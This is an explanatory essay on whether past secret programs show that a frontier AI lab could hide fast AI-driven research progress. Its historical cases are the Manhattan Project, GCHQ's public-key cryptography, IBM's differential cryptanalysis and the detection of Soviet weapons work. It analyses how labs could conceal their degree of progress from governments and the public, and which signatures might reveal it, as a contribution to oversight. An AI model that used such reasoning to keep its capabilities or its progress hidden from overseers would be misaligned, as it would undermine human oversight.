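# Where historical secrecy precedents fail as guides to concealed AI acceleration

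## What it means to conceal AI acceleration

AI acceleration is faster progress in artificial intelligence that comes from using AI systems to do AI research. Most of it happens inside frontier labs, the handful of companies that train the most capable models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Outsiders see the products these companies sell and the figures they choose to publish, but very little of the research. So people have begun to ask whether a lab, or a government working with one, could speed up a great deal before anyone else noticed. Those who try to answer often treat past secret programs as precedents, such as the project that built the atomic bomb, wartime codebreaking, and the hidden weapons work and spy flights of the Cold War. How much these precedents help depends on what a lab would be hiding.

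### How AI systems take part in AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes how the company uses its model Claude to build the next one. It divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineers write code, keep the computing infrastructure running and oversee training, the long computation in which a model learns from data. Researchers choose experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. Until 2023 people did all of this work themselves. Then chatbots began to supply snippets of code for engineers to copy and paste, and from 2025 agents (models that can run code and work through many steps without further instruction) began to write whole files and later to take over whole afternoons of work.

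By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Its work also includes troubleshooting. When an ordinary upgrade made tens of thousands of training jobs crash, an engineer gave Claude the problem with little more than a short text and access to the machines. In about two hours Claude found the one debugging setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this work would normally take two to three days.

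Claude also runs experiments. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The 52-fold figure does not carry over to training real models, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code is, but comparing the models with each other and with the human is fair.

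Choosing what to work on is harder for AI. In one project, Anthropic gave a team of agents an open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic also asked models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the human's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. This second figure, reported in a footnote, is the better guide to how much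 judgement still rests with people.

### Four things that people confuse

"AI is building AI" can mean at least four things, and a lab may be far along in one of them and nowhere near another.

An AI system can write most of the code, and its output is easy to count but hard to interpret. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When the company polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Part of the new output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the supervising engineer estimated would have taken a human four years. The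 fixes were useful, but because no one was going to make them otherwise, they did not bring the next model four years closer.

Automating research tasks means having AI systems complete pieces of the research with little human help. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own measure of this rose from 1% of research and development work in March 2026 to 26% in August. That summer, Claude wrote four-fifths of the code but carried out about a quarter of the work with only high-level supervision. The remaining work limits how much the whole process can speed up. If AI made three-quarters of a job instantaneous and the last quarter took as long as ever, the job would go only four times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic already ran into it when Claude began producing code in bulk and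 human review of that code became the bottleneck.

The acceleration factor is the present pace of overall AI progress divided by the pace before AI contributed much to the research. With a factor of 2, a lab makes as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, gives a worked example. Suppose that in an ordinary year a lab triples both the computing it uses for training and the efficiency of its algorithms, for a ninefold effective scale-up. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, which makes the scale-up 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

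The policy adds that this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, and extending the example shows why. If computing still grows threefold, algorithms must improve 27-fold within the year to reach 81, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gets a similar figure, two to three times the normal rate, and then estimates how much faster researchers must work to achieve it. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If both matter equally and the computing stays fixed, output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must work four to nine times faster. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research speeds up, so Cotra, who works at the evaluation organisation METR, puts the present requirement at perhaps ten times, with a good deal of uncertainty. By the same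 arithmetic, researchers who work four times faster yield an acceleration factor of only about 1.5. An outsider therefore can't infer much about how fast a lab is progressing from how busy its agents are.

Faster progress does not always come from AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that, on an index combining many tests of ability, the best models improved almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. At that time, Claude was writing almost none of Anthropic's code. An acceleration factor measured against the pace of 2023 will therefore be nearly twice as large as one measured against the pace of early 2025, and AI research labour had little to do with the difference. To account for this, Anthropic compares the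 present rate with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed significantly, and asks whether automation plausibly explains much of the rise.

An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of progress into months or less. It requires the acceleration factor to keep climbing, as better AI does better research, which yields better AI. A lab whose factor stayed at 2 for a decade would never have an intelligence explosion. At a factor of 10, a year of earlier progress takes about five weeks. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without people. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not yet reached RSI, and Chan and colleagues judged in September that the gains from automation were still below the level that would set off an explosion, though probably approaching it.

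METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that progress at Anthropic in late 2026 was about twice as fast as before, with AI probably the main cause. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range of uncertainty for that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August, but warns that overall progress will probably lag behind such measures.

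### Models that stay inside

Much of this depends on internal deployment, the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, often before or instead of releasing it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expected the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and some to be used only internally. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive labour, so a model that can do some of their work is worth a lot to the company even if no customer ever uses it.

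In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that it had no plans to release but that its staff were using heavily for coding, agents' work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This may be innocent, since the company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not mean to release, and it described Model 2 in a public risk report. Outsiders therefore know that the model was noticeably better at many internal tasks and that the jump was smaller than the one earlier in the year, but they do not know how much it sped up the research that followed.

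Internal models can also change how fast progress appears to be. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate, but this argument fails once the internal models are included.

### What people hide, and from whom

The people who run a program may conceal its existence, purpose, progress or results. They may conceal these from rivals, their own government and legislature, the public or the program's own staff. Five cases show how much these choices can vary.

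The United States hid the existence of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, from its enemies, the public and nearly all of Congress, and hid the project's purpose from most of the people who worked in its plants. Britain hid the success of its wartime codebreakers at Bletchley Park. Germany did not learn during the war that the British were reading its ciphers, and the British public did not find out until the 1970s. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but hid the purpose of its biological weapons program behind civilian research institutes, deceiving foreign governments, its own public and many junior staff. Soviet radar tracked American U-2 spy planes from their first flights over the country in 1956, so until the Soviets shot one down in 1960, the United States was hiding the flights chiefly from the American public and most of Congress.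 A frontier AI lab in 2026 has customers, a website and the open aim of building more capable AI, so the main thing it can hide from rivals, government and the public is how much progress it has made.

| Main thing hidden | From rivals | From government and legislature | From the public | From its own staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Manhattan Project | Manhattan Project, U-2 flights | Manhattan Project, U-2 flights | – |
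| Purpose | Soviet biological weapons | – | Soviet biological weapons | Manhattan Project, Soviet biological weapons |
| Degree of progress | Frontier lab | Frontier lab | Frontier lab | – |
| Results | Bletchley Park | – | Bletchley Park | – |

Concealment of degree means hiding how far or how fast a program has advanced while everyone knows it exists. None of the four historical cases matches it cleanly. Bletchley Park comes closest, because Germany knew Britain employed codebreakers but misjudged how well they were doing.

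It is also harder to hide information from only one audience than the columns suggest. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. The redactions were aimed at rivals, but they also hid the evidence from legislators and the public.

### Five claimed differences from the old programs

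People who doubt the precedents usually point to five differences between AI labs and past secret programs. Two would make a hidden speed-up easier to conceal or more dangerous, and the other three would make it leak.

1. AI acceleration comes from software, whereas the weapons programs needed special hardware. Uranium plants and missile silos take years to build and stand where an aircraft or a satellite can photograph them. Training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", as Anthropic puts it, partly because their inputs have so many other uses. The data centres themselves are hardly discreet: frontier AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined, according to Chan and colleagues. A photograph of the building, however, does not show what the chips are computing.

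2. Diffusion, the spread of an advance to others by theft, rediscovery, imitation or the movement of people, is faster. A government that stole the design of a bomb still had to make the plutonium. A lab that hears of a better training method can try it on computers it already owns.

3. Labs are under commercial pressure to release what they make. A weapons laboratory had one customer, who preferred silence, while a frontier lab needs revenue to pay for its computing. Stix and colleagues saw an opposite incentive growing, since a company that keeps its best model for its own research may pull further ahead of competitors who would otherwise learn from the release.

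4. The researchers are many and they move about. Frontier labs employ thousands of them, and someone who resigns this month may be working for a competitor the next. The physicists at Los Alamos lived behind a fence, under military security, with censors reading their mail.

5. AI progress compounds. An atomic bomb did not help anyone design a better one, whereas a lab can put an improved model to work on its successor almost at once. If the effect is strong, a lead that a lab hides for a year could be worth far more than a year's lead in an older technology. Chan and colleagues observe that earlier technologies had such loops too, as when better chips ran better tools for designing chips. What may set AI apart is the share of the work that the product itself takes over, and that share depends on how much of the research still has to wait for people, experiments and computing.

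## What past secret programs can and cannot show

A difference between AI labs and weapons programs weakens a precedent only if it bears on why the old program turned out as it did. Any two undertakings differ in many ways, so a list of differences shows little by itself. Finding the relevant ones requires spelling out the reasoning behind the comparison.

### The argument from precedent

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, treats the bomb as a case study for later technologies that could change the world, AI among them. Soviet spies had penetrated the American and British programs. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Ord infers that key ideas would leak from an AI project at a similar rate even if its security matched that of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Rivals would stay close behind, so a developer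 that put off its safety work until it was about to reach powerful AI would have almost no time to do it. In full, the argument runs:

1. A past program had a certain outcome. Soviet spies got the Manhattan Project's secrets out.
2. A certain mechanism produced that outcome. People with access to the work passed it to a rival.
3. The same mechanism is at work in AI labs, where thousands of people know things that a rival would like to have.
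4. Nothing in the labs blocks it.
5. So the labs' secrets will get out as well.

Textbooks usually give only the basic form of an argument from analogy: two things are alike in some respects, one has a further feature, so the other probably has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reports that nobody has turned this form into an acceptable general rule. Counting similarities does not work, because many of them are irrelevant. The philosopher Paul Bartha requires a clear connection between the known similarities and the predicted one, and no critical difference that would undermine that connection. Physicists, for example, once modelled the conduction of heat on the flow of a fluid, but then discovered that heat is not conserved. The philosopher Mary Hesse held that the analogy was no longer acceptable, whatever other similarities remained,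 because conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow.

People often misjudge whether a past program stayed secret. The Manhattan Project has a reputation as a well-kept secret, and it was kept from the American public and most of Congress. But the historian Wellerstein (2013) points out in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* that it was not kept from Stalin. The project can therefore serve as a precedent for either successful or failed secrecy, depending on whom one has in mind.

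Accounts of a past secret program can also get the outcome right and the cause wrong. Germany and Japan never discovered the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein thinks the main reason was not the fences and censors but the Axis powers' lack of almost any working intelligence network inside the United States, and he adds that they missed many high-profile leaks. If he is right, the case doesn't show that a lab could hide its work from competent rivals. A single case is seldom enough to tell whether good security or weak spying kept a secret. Ord argues that the history of the bomb is something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers of the Second World War attempted to build one. Comparing their programs helps to explain why only the United States finished during the war, since no other country committed nearly as much to the effort. The comparison is less useful for studying secrecy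 because the programs were not independent of each other. The British sent their results to the Americans, and the Soviets spied on both.

The feature that gave a past program away may also be missing from AI labs. A uranium plant can be detected by its size, but that doesn't help detect an activity that needs no plant. People mean this when they say that software has no precedent. However, *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which searches the history of atomic spying for "inductive evidence" about AI, observes that deliberate imitation of the Manhattan Project could make AI development more like the nuclear case.

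A mechanism seen in past secret programs may also be present in AI development but be blocked by something new. Spies might copy a lab's methods as readily as earlier spies copied the design of the atomic bomb, yet gain little if the lab has moved to better methods by the time their own side can use the copied ones.

An argument that holds up against all this is still weaker than it sounds. If each of the four premises has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Even if a premise is false, a lab's secrets may still get out by a route that didn't exist at Los Alamos.

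### What critics make of Manhattan and Apollo

Wellerstein found people calling almost every week for a new Manhattan Project, whether for cancer, solar power or nutritional supplements. The phrase was rare during the Cold War and became common only after the Soviet Union fell. By 2019 some of these calls were for AI, and in late 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to set up a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work.

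Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, replied that the Apollo program would be a better model. They argue that the Manhattan Project was a classified military effort to build one thing, whereas AI is useful almost everywhere, and developing it in secret would destroy the public trust its adoption depends on. They also think that trying to keep knowledge of AGI secret will probably fail, because advances have spread quickly around the world since 2017. That may be good policy advice, but Apollo is nearly useless as a precedent for concealment because the United States went to the moon in public. Even as a model of national effort, Apollo is more admired now than it was then. Wellerstein recalls that many Americans at the time regarded it as extravagant propaganda.

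In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), Martin and Halina object that comparing AI efforts to such projects relies on the prestige of famous successes. Calls for a Manhattan Project for AI were already common when they wrote. They argued that physicists had worked out the principles of fission before the project began, while nobody understands the principles of intelligence. They also argued that the bomb was a clearly defined engineering problem, and that emigration from Europe, followed by the war, had put an unusual share of the world's experts to work on one goal under military control. Those experts were motivated by fear of a Nazi bomb, and their funding was unparalleled. The funding argument is weaker now, given what frontier companies spend.

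Martin and Halina discuss whether a crash program would succeed, so most of the differences they draw between the Manhattan Project and AI research have little to do with secrecy. One difference does matter for secrecy, though they do not use it that way. Everyone on the Manhattan Project knew they had succeeded after the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, but AI research has no equivalent test. If a lab's progress gradually doubles in speed, there is no single event for staff to leak or outsiders to detect. Even people inside the lab may be unsure how fast it is progressing.

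Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Critics of the comparison often point out that AI is intangible, that it changes fast, that private companies lead it, and that outsiders have trouble verifying what anyone is doing with it. Some researchers try to address these objections by comparing advanced chips to uranium, as a physical input that governments can control. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and nothing in the nuclear world corresponds to releasing a trained model that anyone can copy.

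Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that people can use nuclear history to find a vocabulary for rivalry, learn which policies failed and make bold proposals respectable, none of which requires a close likeness. Discovering that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. This seems right, but it only defends using the comparison for suggestions and warnings. Predicting whether a lab could hide an acceleration for a year requires the two cases to be alike in the specific mechanism involved. Ord is careful to describe the history of the bomb as the story of another traveller's journey in a nearby land, which offers less guidance than a map would.

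### The secrets that never came out

Collecting many past secrets to see how long they lasted does not get around the weakness of any single precedent, because of a selection effect. Historians can study only the secrets that came out. Suppose that governments and companies kept twenty secrets, of which ten came out and ten never will. Half of them got out, but a historian would find that all ten of the known secrets did, and may well conclude that secrets always come out. The historian's files would look the same if those ten had come from a total of twelve secrets or a hundred, although the true share that got out would then be 83% or 10%.

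The bias also makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are. A secret that began in 1990 and lasted three years is known by now, but one that began the same year and will last sixty is not, so any average over the known cases is too low.

The known cases are also not a random sample. Some came out because spies, defectors or journalists obtained them, and others because the people keeping them secret chose to disclose them. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, an account from inside GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, Ellis writes that cryptographers normally disclose secrets only after it is clear that further secrecy would bring no benefit.

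Some inferences hold despite the missing cases. If one organisation kept a secret for 28 years, then a secret can last that long, no matter how many other cases remain unknown. But historians cannot use the known cases to calculate a rate, such as the share of secrets that leak within five years. Precedents are therefore better evidence that concealment is possible than that it would be detected.

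Ellis's own work was once among the missing cases. A historian who listed secret breakthroughs in 1996 would have left out public-key cryptography, because the public believed academics at Stanford and MIT had invented it first.

### A breakthrough that needed no factory

Until 1970 cryptographers thought it obvious that two people could not communicate securely unless they first shared a secret key. Distributing these keys gave the armed forces great trouble. Then Ellis came across a wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories that described an odd way to protect a telephone call. The person receiving the call adds noise to the line and subtracts it at their end. An eavesdropper hears the noise, and the caller needs no key.

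Ellis wondered in bed one night whether the same trick would work for written messages. Within minutes he had proved that it would, and he set out the proof in an internal report in January 1970. The recipient picks a random number, looks it up in an enormous table and sends the result openly. The sender uses this result and a second table to scramble the message. The recipient unscrambles it with a third table and the random number, which only the recipient knows. If the tables are large and irregular enough, an eavesdropper with copies of all three still cannot recover the message. No one could build such tables, and Ellis, who thought he was weak at number theory, left the search for a practical method to colleagues.

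*A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes Clifford Cocks's method in a few short paragraphs. The recipient multiplies two large primes and sends the product, N, to the sender. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and sends back the remainder. The recipient can easily recover the message using the two primes, but an eavesdropper who has only N must first factorise it. For example, the primes 5 and 7 give an N of 35. To send the message 2, the sender raises 2 to the 35th power, divides by 35 and sends the remainder, 18. For a message this small, the recipient can recover the 2 by raising 18 to the fifth power and taking the remainder after division by 7. Anyone can factorise 35, but when N is hundreds of digits long, the sender's and recipient's calculations are still easy while factorising N is hopeless.

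Two months later Malcolm Williamson wrote up another scheme, and some time after that he devised a simpler one that lets two people agree on a key in public. Both start with the same known number, x. One raises x to a secret power, a, and the other raises it to a secret power, b. Each divides the result by a large number they both know and sends the other the remainder. Each then raises the remainder they received to their own secret power, divides by the same large number and keeps the new remainder. This gives both of them the same key, which an eavesdropper cannot work out.

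Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, unaware of the British work, presented public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976 and published their key exchange in November. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA. Ellis calls the differences between RSA and Cocks's method superficial. GCHQ said nothing publicly for another twenty years. According to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*, Diffie met Ellis in 1982 and learned only that the outside researchers had done more with the idea than GCHQ had.

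Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, dates GCHQ's disclosure to 1 December 1997, a few days after Ellis died. Cocks gave a public lecture on the work on 18 December. Other accounts contain slips. Asecuritysite's *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019) overstates the period of secrecy as more than three decades, ETHW's *Milestone-Proposal:Invention of Public-key Cryptography* misdates Cocks's solution to 1974, and NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* wrongly credits it to Ellis. The dates on the original papers are better evidence, but the public has them only from GCHQ, which was claiming priority. Schneier reports that experts believe the claim, and Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted it.

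### A hidden strength

American cryptographers kept differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, to themselves for longer. A team at IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and it became the national standard for civilian use in 1977. DES scrambles a message in sixteen rounds and mixes in part of a secret key each time. An attacker who doesn't know the key soon loses track of a message passing through the rounds. In differential cryptanalysis, the attacker follows two messages at once and looks only at the difference between them. DES combines the same key bits with both messages, so the key drops out of the difference.

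Small lookup tables called S-boxes then turn each difference into another, with some output differences more likely than others. For one input difference, a single output difference occurs in eight of the 32 possible input pairs, where an even spread over the sixteen possible output differences would give two. An attacker who can get the machine to encrypt enough well-chosen pairs can follow a likely chain of differences through the rounds and work out the key from the pairs that match it.

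*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) reveals that the IBM team, which included Coppersmith, knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and designed the cipher's S-boxes to withstand it. After talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), which had advised on the design, IBM published the cipher without explaining its design choices, because the explanation would have revealed the method and reduced the American lead in codebreaking. Outsiders noticed the omission and correctly concluded that IBM was hiding something, but many suspected a trap door, a weakness that only the designers could exploit, when IBM was actually hiding how it had strengthened the cipher.

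Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against a different cipher in 1988. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who had been working on it since 1988, published papers on it soon after. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. They estimated that breaking the full sixteen rounds would require the target machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing, which Coppersmith considers infeasible.

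| Result | Known in secret | Found in the open | Head start | Disclosed | Time until disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months | December 1997 | 27 years 11 months |
| RSA | Cocks, 20 November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months | December 1997 | 24 years |
| Key exchange | Williamson, between January 1974 and 10 August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months to 2 years 10 months | December 1997 | 21 to 24 years |
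| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Murphy, Biham and Shamir, 1990 | about 16 years | May 1994 | about 20 years |

The head start for the key exchange is a range because the record doesn't establish when Williamson thought of it. He wrote it up on 10 August 1976, but Ellis says he had the idea much earlier. The head start for differential cryptanalysis shrinks to 14 years if one counts den Boer's partial discovery.

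These results are a precedent for secret software, since they needed no plant or test site, and outsiders learned of them only by rediscovering them or when those keeping the secret disclosed it. Their head starts are probably shorter than is typical for such secrets, because the table leaves out any result that GCHQ has and nobody outside has rediscovered.

The longest-kept secret was that GCHQ had discovered public-key cryptography first, which academics did not learn for two decades after they had the mathematics in 1976. Historians were likewise long unaware of Colossus, Britain's wartime codebreaking computer. Outsiders knew that intelligence agencies studied ciphers, but could not tell how far the agencies had got. This concealment of degree is closer to a frontier lab's position than the secrecy around the atomic bomb is. Rivals might match a lab's method and still not learn that the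 lab had been using it for a year.

### Where the likeness ends

Anyone who read Cocks's note, or came up with the same idea, had the whole discovery. AI acceleration is a continuing process, so someone who copies or rediscovers one of a lab's methods gets only part of what makes the lab fast.

A lab that speeds up also has to hide the process while it runs, using its methods month after month with staff and large amounts of computing. GCHQ could lock a few papers in a safe, and by Schneier's account it never understood their significance. If a lab runs a 2% risk of exposure each month, its chance of staying hidden is 78% for one year (0.98 to the twelfth power) and about one in a thousand for 28 years. But no lab needs 28 years, because at an acceleration factor of 2 even a single hidden year would matter, and all but possibly one of the head starts in the table were longer than that.

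Cocks's work also differs from AI research in how much computing it needed. Cocks needed almost none, while Cotra's estimate of how research speeds up gives computing as much weight as labour. An individual training method may spread and be concealed much as Cocks's algorithm was, since it is short and anyone with the right machines can use it. But the research program that runs on those machines fills buildings and draws power, so secret programs that had factories are better precedents for it.

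## Physical signatures that gave weapons programs away

A weapons program's factories are hard to hide. A signature is an observable trace that lets an outsider infer that a program exists or what it does. Weapons programs have left four main kinds: emissions such as fallout, waste gas and hot water; construction sites visible in aerial photographs; unusual orders for materials and electricity; and a sudden halt in scientists' publications.

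How much a signature proves depends on what else could have caused it. Fresh bomb debris in the air has almost no innocent explanation, but many harmless sites have double fences.

### Fallout over the Pacific

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, without announcing it. Five days later an American WB-29 weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters that trapped dust from the air, and after it landed a Geiger counter picked up radioactivity on them. This was the detection network's 112th alert (Burr 2009, National Security Archive). Earthquakes and other natural events had set off the first 111. On 9 September the director of the CIA could tell President Truman only of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific, in a memo that Foreign Policy later highlighted.

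More planes went up to collect samples. British aircraft caught the cloud north of Scotland after Washington warned London that it was coming, and the US Navy found debris in rainwater it had been collecting in Alaska and Washington. Chemists could then date the explosion, because a bomb creates many radioactive isotopes at once, in roughly known proportions, and each decays at its own fixed rate. Suppose one isotope halves every 13 days and another hardly changes in a month. If the ratio of the first to the second is a quarter of what it would be in fresh debris, the explosion happened 26 days ago. Chemists could also tell a bomb from a reactor by checking whether the isotopes all gave about the same date, since a reactor makes them over months.

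The Air Force's analysts dated the explosion to between 27 and 30 August. They concluded that the bomb had a plutonium core inside a uranium tamper, a heavy shell that holds the core together for an instant longer. Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. The network had been running routinely only since that spring, and without it the test might have remained secret, according to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*.

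American analysts could not tell from the debris how many more bombs the Soviet Union could make, or how it had built one years before they expected it to. According to Burr, the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951. Fallout also appears only after a program has succeeded. Holloway writes that the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb program before its first test in August 1953.

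Even this source did not last, because a 1963 treaty drove nuclear tests underground and Soviet engineers gradually learned to stop radioactive gas from escaping. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* quotes a 1965 American estimate of Soviet warhead technology that relied almost entirely on tests up to 1962 and extrapolation from them.

### A gas that filters don't stop

Plutonium forms inside uranium fuel in a reactor. To extract it, a reprocessing plant chops up the used fuel and dissolves it in acid, which releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas produced by fission. Krypton barely reacts with anything, so ordinary filters let it through and rain does not wash it out of the air. Its half-life is 10.8 years, long enough for it to spread around the world. *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* (Schoeppner, 2018) describes British Canberra aircraft that flew secretly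 over the Soviet Union and brought back bottles of high-altitude air to test for the gas. Plants could capture the krypton, for example by cooling it until it liquefies, but this is costly and probably no plant does it.

In the 1980s independent scientists used published measurements of krypton-85 to estimate how much plutonium the Soviet Union had made. Once the figures are corrected for decay, the calculation is:

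Soviet plutonium = (all krypton-85 released − krypton-85 from bomb tests and other countries' plants) ÷ krypton-85 released per kilogram of plutonium

Albright, Levi and von Hippel (1985), in *Stopping the Production of Fissile Materials for Weapons*, found that the Soviet Union had released about as much krypton-85 as the United States by the end of 1984. They inferred that the Soviet plutonium stockpile was roughly comparable to the American one, which they put at about 100 tonnes. This assumes that most of the Soviet gas came from reactors making plutonium for weapons. The assumption matters because the amount of krypton-85 per kilogram of plutonium depends on the reactor. Schoeppner gives about 17 terabecquerels (a measure of radioactivity) for one kind of weapons reactor and at least 32 for a typical power reactor. A release of 17,000 terabecquerels could mean about a tonne of plutonium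 from the first or at most about 530 kilograms from the second.

The krypton-85 method estimates a whole country's total plutonium production over many years. It does not measure uranium for bombs, and Albright and colleagues had no evidence of the size of the Soviet stock of weapon-grade uranium. The method has also become less sensitive, because decades of reprocessing have left so much krypton-85 in the air that a small plant's plume soon disappears into the background. Schoeppner calculates that a 90% chance of finding a plant that separates only one or two bombs' worth of plutonium a year, somewhere in an area the size of the United States, would require about 150 air samples a day.

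### Orders and power lines

In December 1946 a chemical engineer from a plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it had begun making 500 kilograms of calcium metal a day for the Soviet Union. Lowenhaupt recounts in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* how he and other American intelligence analysts interpreted this report. The Soviets wanted 30 tons a month, while American companies made only three to five tons a year for uses outside the atomic program. The Soviets also wanted the calcium distilled to a purity unfamiliar in German industry. Calcium can turn uranium compounds into the metal used as reactor fuel, but traces of boron in the calcium would absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction, a problem that doesn't arise when calcium is used to make railway bearings.

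By June 1947 the analysts had inferred that the Soviet Union was planning two plutonium reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts. The first turned out to be 100 megawatts, and later reactors brought the total to perhaps 700 or 800 by the mid-1950s. The analysts' guess at scale was decent, but their timing was worse. When the Soviets sent Bitterfeld more realistic purity requirements in February 1947, the analysts attributed them to a preliminary experiment, but a research reactor had already started up in Moscow on Christmas Day 1946. Lowenhaupt admits that their guesses were six months late.

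Electricity use was another lead. Bomb-grade uranium has to be enriched to raise its share of the isotope uranium-235. Early plants did this by gaseous diffusion, forcing a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, and a plant's output was proportional to the power it used. In August 1958 Charles Reeves, a CIA analyst who had once controlled the flow of electricity around Boston, found a photograph of the Urals power grid's control room in a Soviet magazine. Censors had taped over the names and meters on the wall diagram. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how Reeves worked out what the diagram showed by comparing it with Soviet technical journals, reports from returning prisoners of war, and photographs taken by spy balloons. In April 1959 he concluded that the enrichment plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk drew 1,000 megawatts, give or take 15%. Photographs taken by a U-2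 spy plane that July showed that his estimate was only about 10% too high. Reeves had also traced up to 100 megawatts to another atomic complex but could not tell what it was for. The U-2 photographs showed that it made and stored nuclear weapons.

### What cameras found at Dimona and Natanz

Soviet planners knew that foreigners would look for their plants from the air. In 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, argued for putting the first plutonium complex beside a lake, because cooling towers would give off telltale steam. When told that a lake would help enemy pilots navigate, Kurchatov replied, in a remark Bukharin quotes, that this part of the Urals was full of lakes with similar shapes. But a reactor cooled by lake water still had to release its heat. Albright and colleagues published infrared images of hot water streaming from American reactors and noted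 that satellites could find hidden reactors the same way.

Even good photographs were hard to interpret. *Mission to Birch Woods*, a CIA memoir, reports that experts needed months to make sense of U-2 pictures of Soviet atomic plants, because Soviet engineers had designed the plants themselves rather than copying American ones.

Israel began building a reactor with French help near Dimona, in the Negev desert, in the late 1950s. Dino Brugioni, who interpreted photographs for the CIA, later recalled that U-2s had photographed the site in 1958. If so, the pictures had little effect. The National Security Archive (2015) reports that the US government first learned of the project in the summer of 1960, when an American corporate official mentioned it to diplomats in Tel Aviv. When the American ambassador asked about the site, a surprised Israeli official improvised that it was a textile plant.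 Someone at the French atomic energy agency denied helping Israel build a nuclear power reactor. The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* calls this denial a deliberate attempt to mislead, since Dimona's reactor was not meant to generate power.

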